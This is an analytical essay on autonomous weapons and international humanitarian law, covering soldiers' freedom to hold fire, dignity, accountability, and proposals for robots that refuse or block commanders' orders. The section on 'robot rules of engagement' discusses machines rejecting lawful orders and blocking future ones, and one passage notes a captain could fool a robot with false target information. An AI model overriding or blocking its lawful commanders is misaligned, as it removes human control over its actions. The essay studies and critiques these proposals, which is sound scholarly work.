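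Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that democracies will go to war more easily if fewer of their soldiers die. Better robots would make this objection stronger, because voters would also see fewer dead civilians. Heller points out that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, which is true but doesn't make the effect harmless. Still, the objection is a weak argument for human control, because a remotely steered robot keeps soldiers just as safe.

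### Holding fire when the law allows shooting

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow IHL better than soldiers. They still want a person to be able to intervene while the weapon is engaging a target, because IHL permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never obliges them to.

One example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot at him but didn't feel like it, partly because a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature".

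People usually defend a soldier's choice to spare a lawful target as compassion, and opponents reply that soldiers also feel anger and hatred. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid that dispute by defending the choice itself, even when the soldier makes it on a whim. A soldier who can hold fire keeps some humanity in war, and the person in the sights can still hope to be spared. A machine that attacks every lawful target takes away both. It could also push armies towards always using all the force the law allows.

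Robots that comply better with the law could still kill more people than soldiers would, if soldiers often choose not to shoot when the law allows it. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers on one campaign kill ten civilians by mistake but spare 15 enemy soldiers they could lawfully have shot. Robots on the same campaign kill four civilians and all 15 enemy soldiers. The robots have the better legal record, but nine more people die. Trabucco and Heller argue that banning machines that comply better would mean preferring more death to less, but that is true only if soldiers rarely hold fire in this way.

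It is hard to know how often soldiers spare an enemy out of mercy. Heller cites figures showing that about 90 percent of soldiers in the Vietnam War fired at the enemy in combat. But this is weak evidence about mercy, because a soldier who fired in one encounter may have spared someone in another, and one who never fired may only have been protecting himself.

An army could also build restraint into the machine, for example by forbidding it to shoot enemy soldiers who have no weapon in their hands, just as rules of engagement often demand more restraint than the law does. That rule would have saved Orwell's man, but it couldn't save someone for a reason nobody had anticipated. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their case, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering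 could outweigh the value of choice. Their argument therefore still holds if robots get better at recognizing targets, but it doesn't rule out autonomous robots in every case.

### Dignity and blame

Another common objection is that a machine violates human dignity by treating the person it kills as a data point. Heller answers that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the people below either. During the Cold War, the American CAPTOR mine could launch a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came within range. Anyone who accepts those weapons will find it hard to reject autonomous ones for this reason alone.

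The objection has more force against ground robots, because a person can stand a few metres from one and beg for mercy. Heller quotes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that begging a human might be worse, since the human could show pity but chooses not to. People will disagree about which is worse, and better sensors won't settle it. Heller admits that nobody can refute the view that death by machine is a wrong no number of saved lives can outweigh. But even Robert Sparrow, who considers these weapons wrong in themselves, grants that there would be a strong case for them if they killed fewer non-combatants.

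Better performance would shrink the responsibility gap without closing it. If robots cut wrongful deaths from 100 to ten, there might still be nobody to convict for the ten. The chance to prosecute someone hardly justifies 90 extra deaths, so the gap is a weak reason to reject the robots, though it is a good reason to investigate each death and compensate the family.

### The dilemma of refusal

Soldiers have a legal duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, which gives civilians some protection from a criminal commander. Replacing soldiers with robots creates a dilemma, because a robot that always obeys will carry out a massacre if ordered to, but one that can refuse takes a decision away from its commander, who may be right.

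Human refusal is not a very reliable check on illegal orders. Heller cites a study of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets, 59 percent of whom were willing to follow an order to shoot at people not positively identified as combatants. He concludes that soldiers are probably far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them, and that a robot with the basic rules of IHL built in would be an improvement.

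But 41 percent of those exhausted cadets were not willing. If ten cadets from the whole group each decided alone, the chance that all ten would obey would be about half of one percent. The chance would be higher in a real squad, because soldiers put pressure on each other. Even so, a commander who wants a massacre still needs many people to cooperate. Ten robots with the same software and the same information will probably all obey or all refuse. More accurate robots would not remove this danger, because it comes from whoever controls the software.

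The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose work Heller cites, would require two-key permission to change a robot's built-in rules of war. This could stop a rogue captain from removing them, but not a government that holds both keys. A captain might also get around the rules by falsely telling the robot that a village is an enemy camp, unless the robot can check.

### Robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard offer a detailed way for a machine to decide when to refuse, which they call "robot rules of engagement". Suppose a captain orders an armed robot to destroy a van behind a market because the captain thinks it contains rockets. The robot would proceed as follows:

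1. It authenticates the order, to make sure that it came from the captain.
2. It runs three checks and keeps repeating them. Is the van a military target? Would the harm to civilians be excessive? Has the captain taken all practicable precautions? If the camera shows people lifting stretchers out of the van, the first check may fail.
3. It compares the order with treaties, customary law and the army's own manuals, and looks for signs that the captain is acting out of revenge or fear. If the van does hold rockets but the army has banned heavy weapons near markets, the order fails here, even if IHL would allow it.
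4. It lets the order go ahead, repeating the checks if necessary, or refuses.

A robot can refuse an order in three ways. In a passive refusal, the robot tells the captain about the problem and accepts a similar order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but leaves the captain free to give similar ones. In a preventative refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future.

The choice between passive and preventative refusal determines who controls the gun. After a passive refusal, an honest captain who had overlooked the stretchers can reconsider, but a murderous one can repeat the order. A preventative refusal stops the murderous captain, but it also stops the honest one when the robot has mistaken a rocket crate for a stretcher.

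Both human judgment and automatic overrides have failed. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Heller, the crew ignored the ship's combat system, which showed that the aircraft was climbing. Grimal and Pollard think their rules might have prevented the launch by detecting the airliner's identification signal. They model a helpful override on the anti-stall system in aircraft, but acknowledge that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019.

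A robot could easily refuse more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose it screens 1,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and refuses nine of the unlawful ones and 2 percent of the lawful ones. It would refuse about 29 orders, of which about 20 were lawful. An army could send those 29 to a second officer outside the captain's unit. A person would still make the final decision, but not the person who gave the order. This would work for the van, which may stay parked for an hour, but not for a squad that needs covering fire immediately.

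Grimal and Pollard would also let the machine reject a lawful order if it detected human error behind it, which goes well beyond a soldier's duty to disobey. A captain who lost a friend an hour ago may be angry but still right about the van. The second step has a similar problem, since weighing dead civilians against a destroyed tank requires a value judgment. Heller is probably right that soldiers have no reliable method for this either, but a robot that refuses an order on this ground would substitute its designers' judgment for the captain's.

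Grimal and Pollard prefer a passive refusal when the order is to launch nuclear weapons, because they think strategic decisions should stay with humans. The machine would provide something like a "gut feeling", which the commander could overrule. They thus give the commander the final say in the case where a wrong order would do the most damage.

Grimal and Pollard are firmer about torture. In one scenario, a command-centre AI orders a humanoid robot to obtain information "by any means necessary". They say the robot should ask what this means and refuse to torture anyone, even if the army's manual allows it. They note that the United States narrowed its definition of torture under President George W. Bush, and insist that manuals may explain treaties but not weaken them. But a government that rewrites its manual can usually rewrite its robots' software too. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge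 that some states might program such machines to make sure that soldiers follow certain orders.

### Authority over soldiers

If a machine could judge targets perfectly, that would be a much stronger reason to let it control a gun than to let it command people. A gun may have to fire within a second, so asking an officer first can make the shot too late, but an order to take a hill is seldom that urgent. If software is better at choosing which hill to take, an officer can adopt its advice as an order, and the army gets nearly all the benefit of the better judgment. When there is no time to ask an officer, as with an incoming shell, a commander's standing order to take cover at the alarm is enough.

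In a footnote, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a fighter aircraft that judges better than its pilot should outrank the pilot. In their example, the aircraft calculates that a shot is lawful and likely to influence the battle, but the pilot holds fire on instinct and the battle is lost. They leave open whether the pilot should face a court martial. If the answer were yes, the pilot would lose the freedom to hold fire that Shany and Shereshevsky defend, without any person having decided that this shot was important enough to justify that loss.

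Another footnote describes a more attractive case for machine authority, in which a robot acts as a kind of military police officer. Suppose soldiers are beating a prisoner and the robot tells them to stop. They already have a legal duty to stop, so they would be guilty whether or not the robot had authority over them. The robot could still do a lot of good by recording the beating and alerting an officer. To arrest the soldiers, the robot would need legal authority, which a commander could grant for a particular kind of case.

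Heller's defence of autonomous weapons also makes it harder to argue for machine commanders. He responds to the objection that only a moral being may decide to kill by arguing that the weapon only carries out rules that people gave it, so a human has made the decision. By the same reasoning, software that ordered a platoon up a hill would be carrying out somebody's rules, and the soldiers could ask whether that person had any authority over them, which a civilian programmer would not have. Anyone who wants a machine to command in its own right has to argue that it does make decisions, and then needs a different answer to the moral objection.
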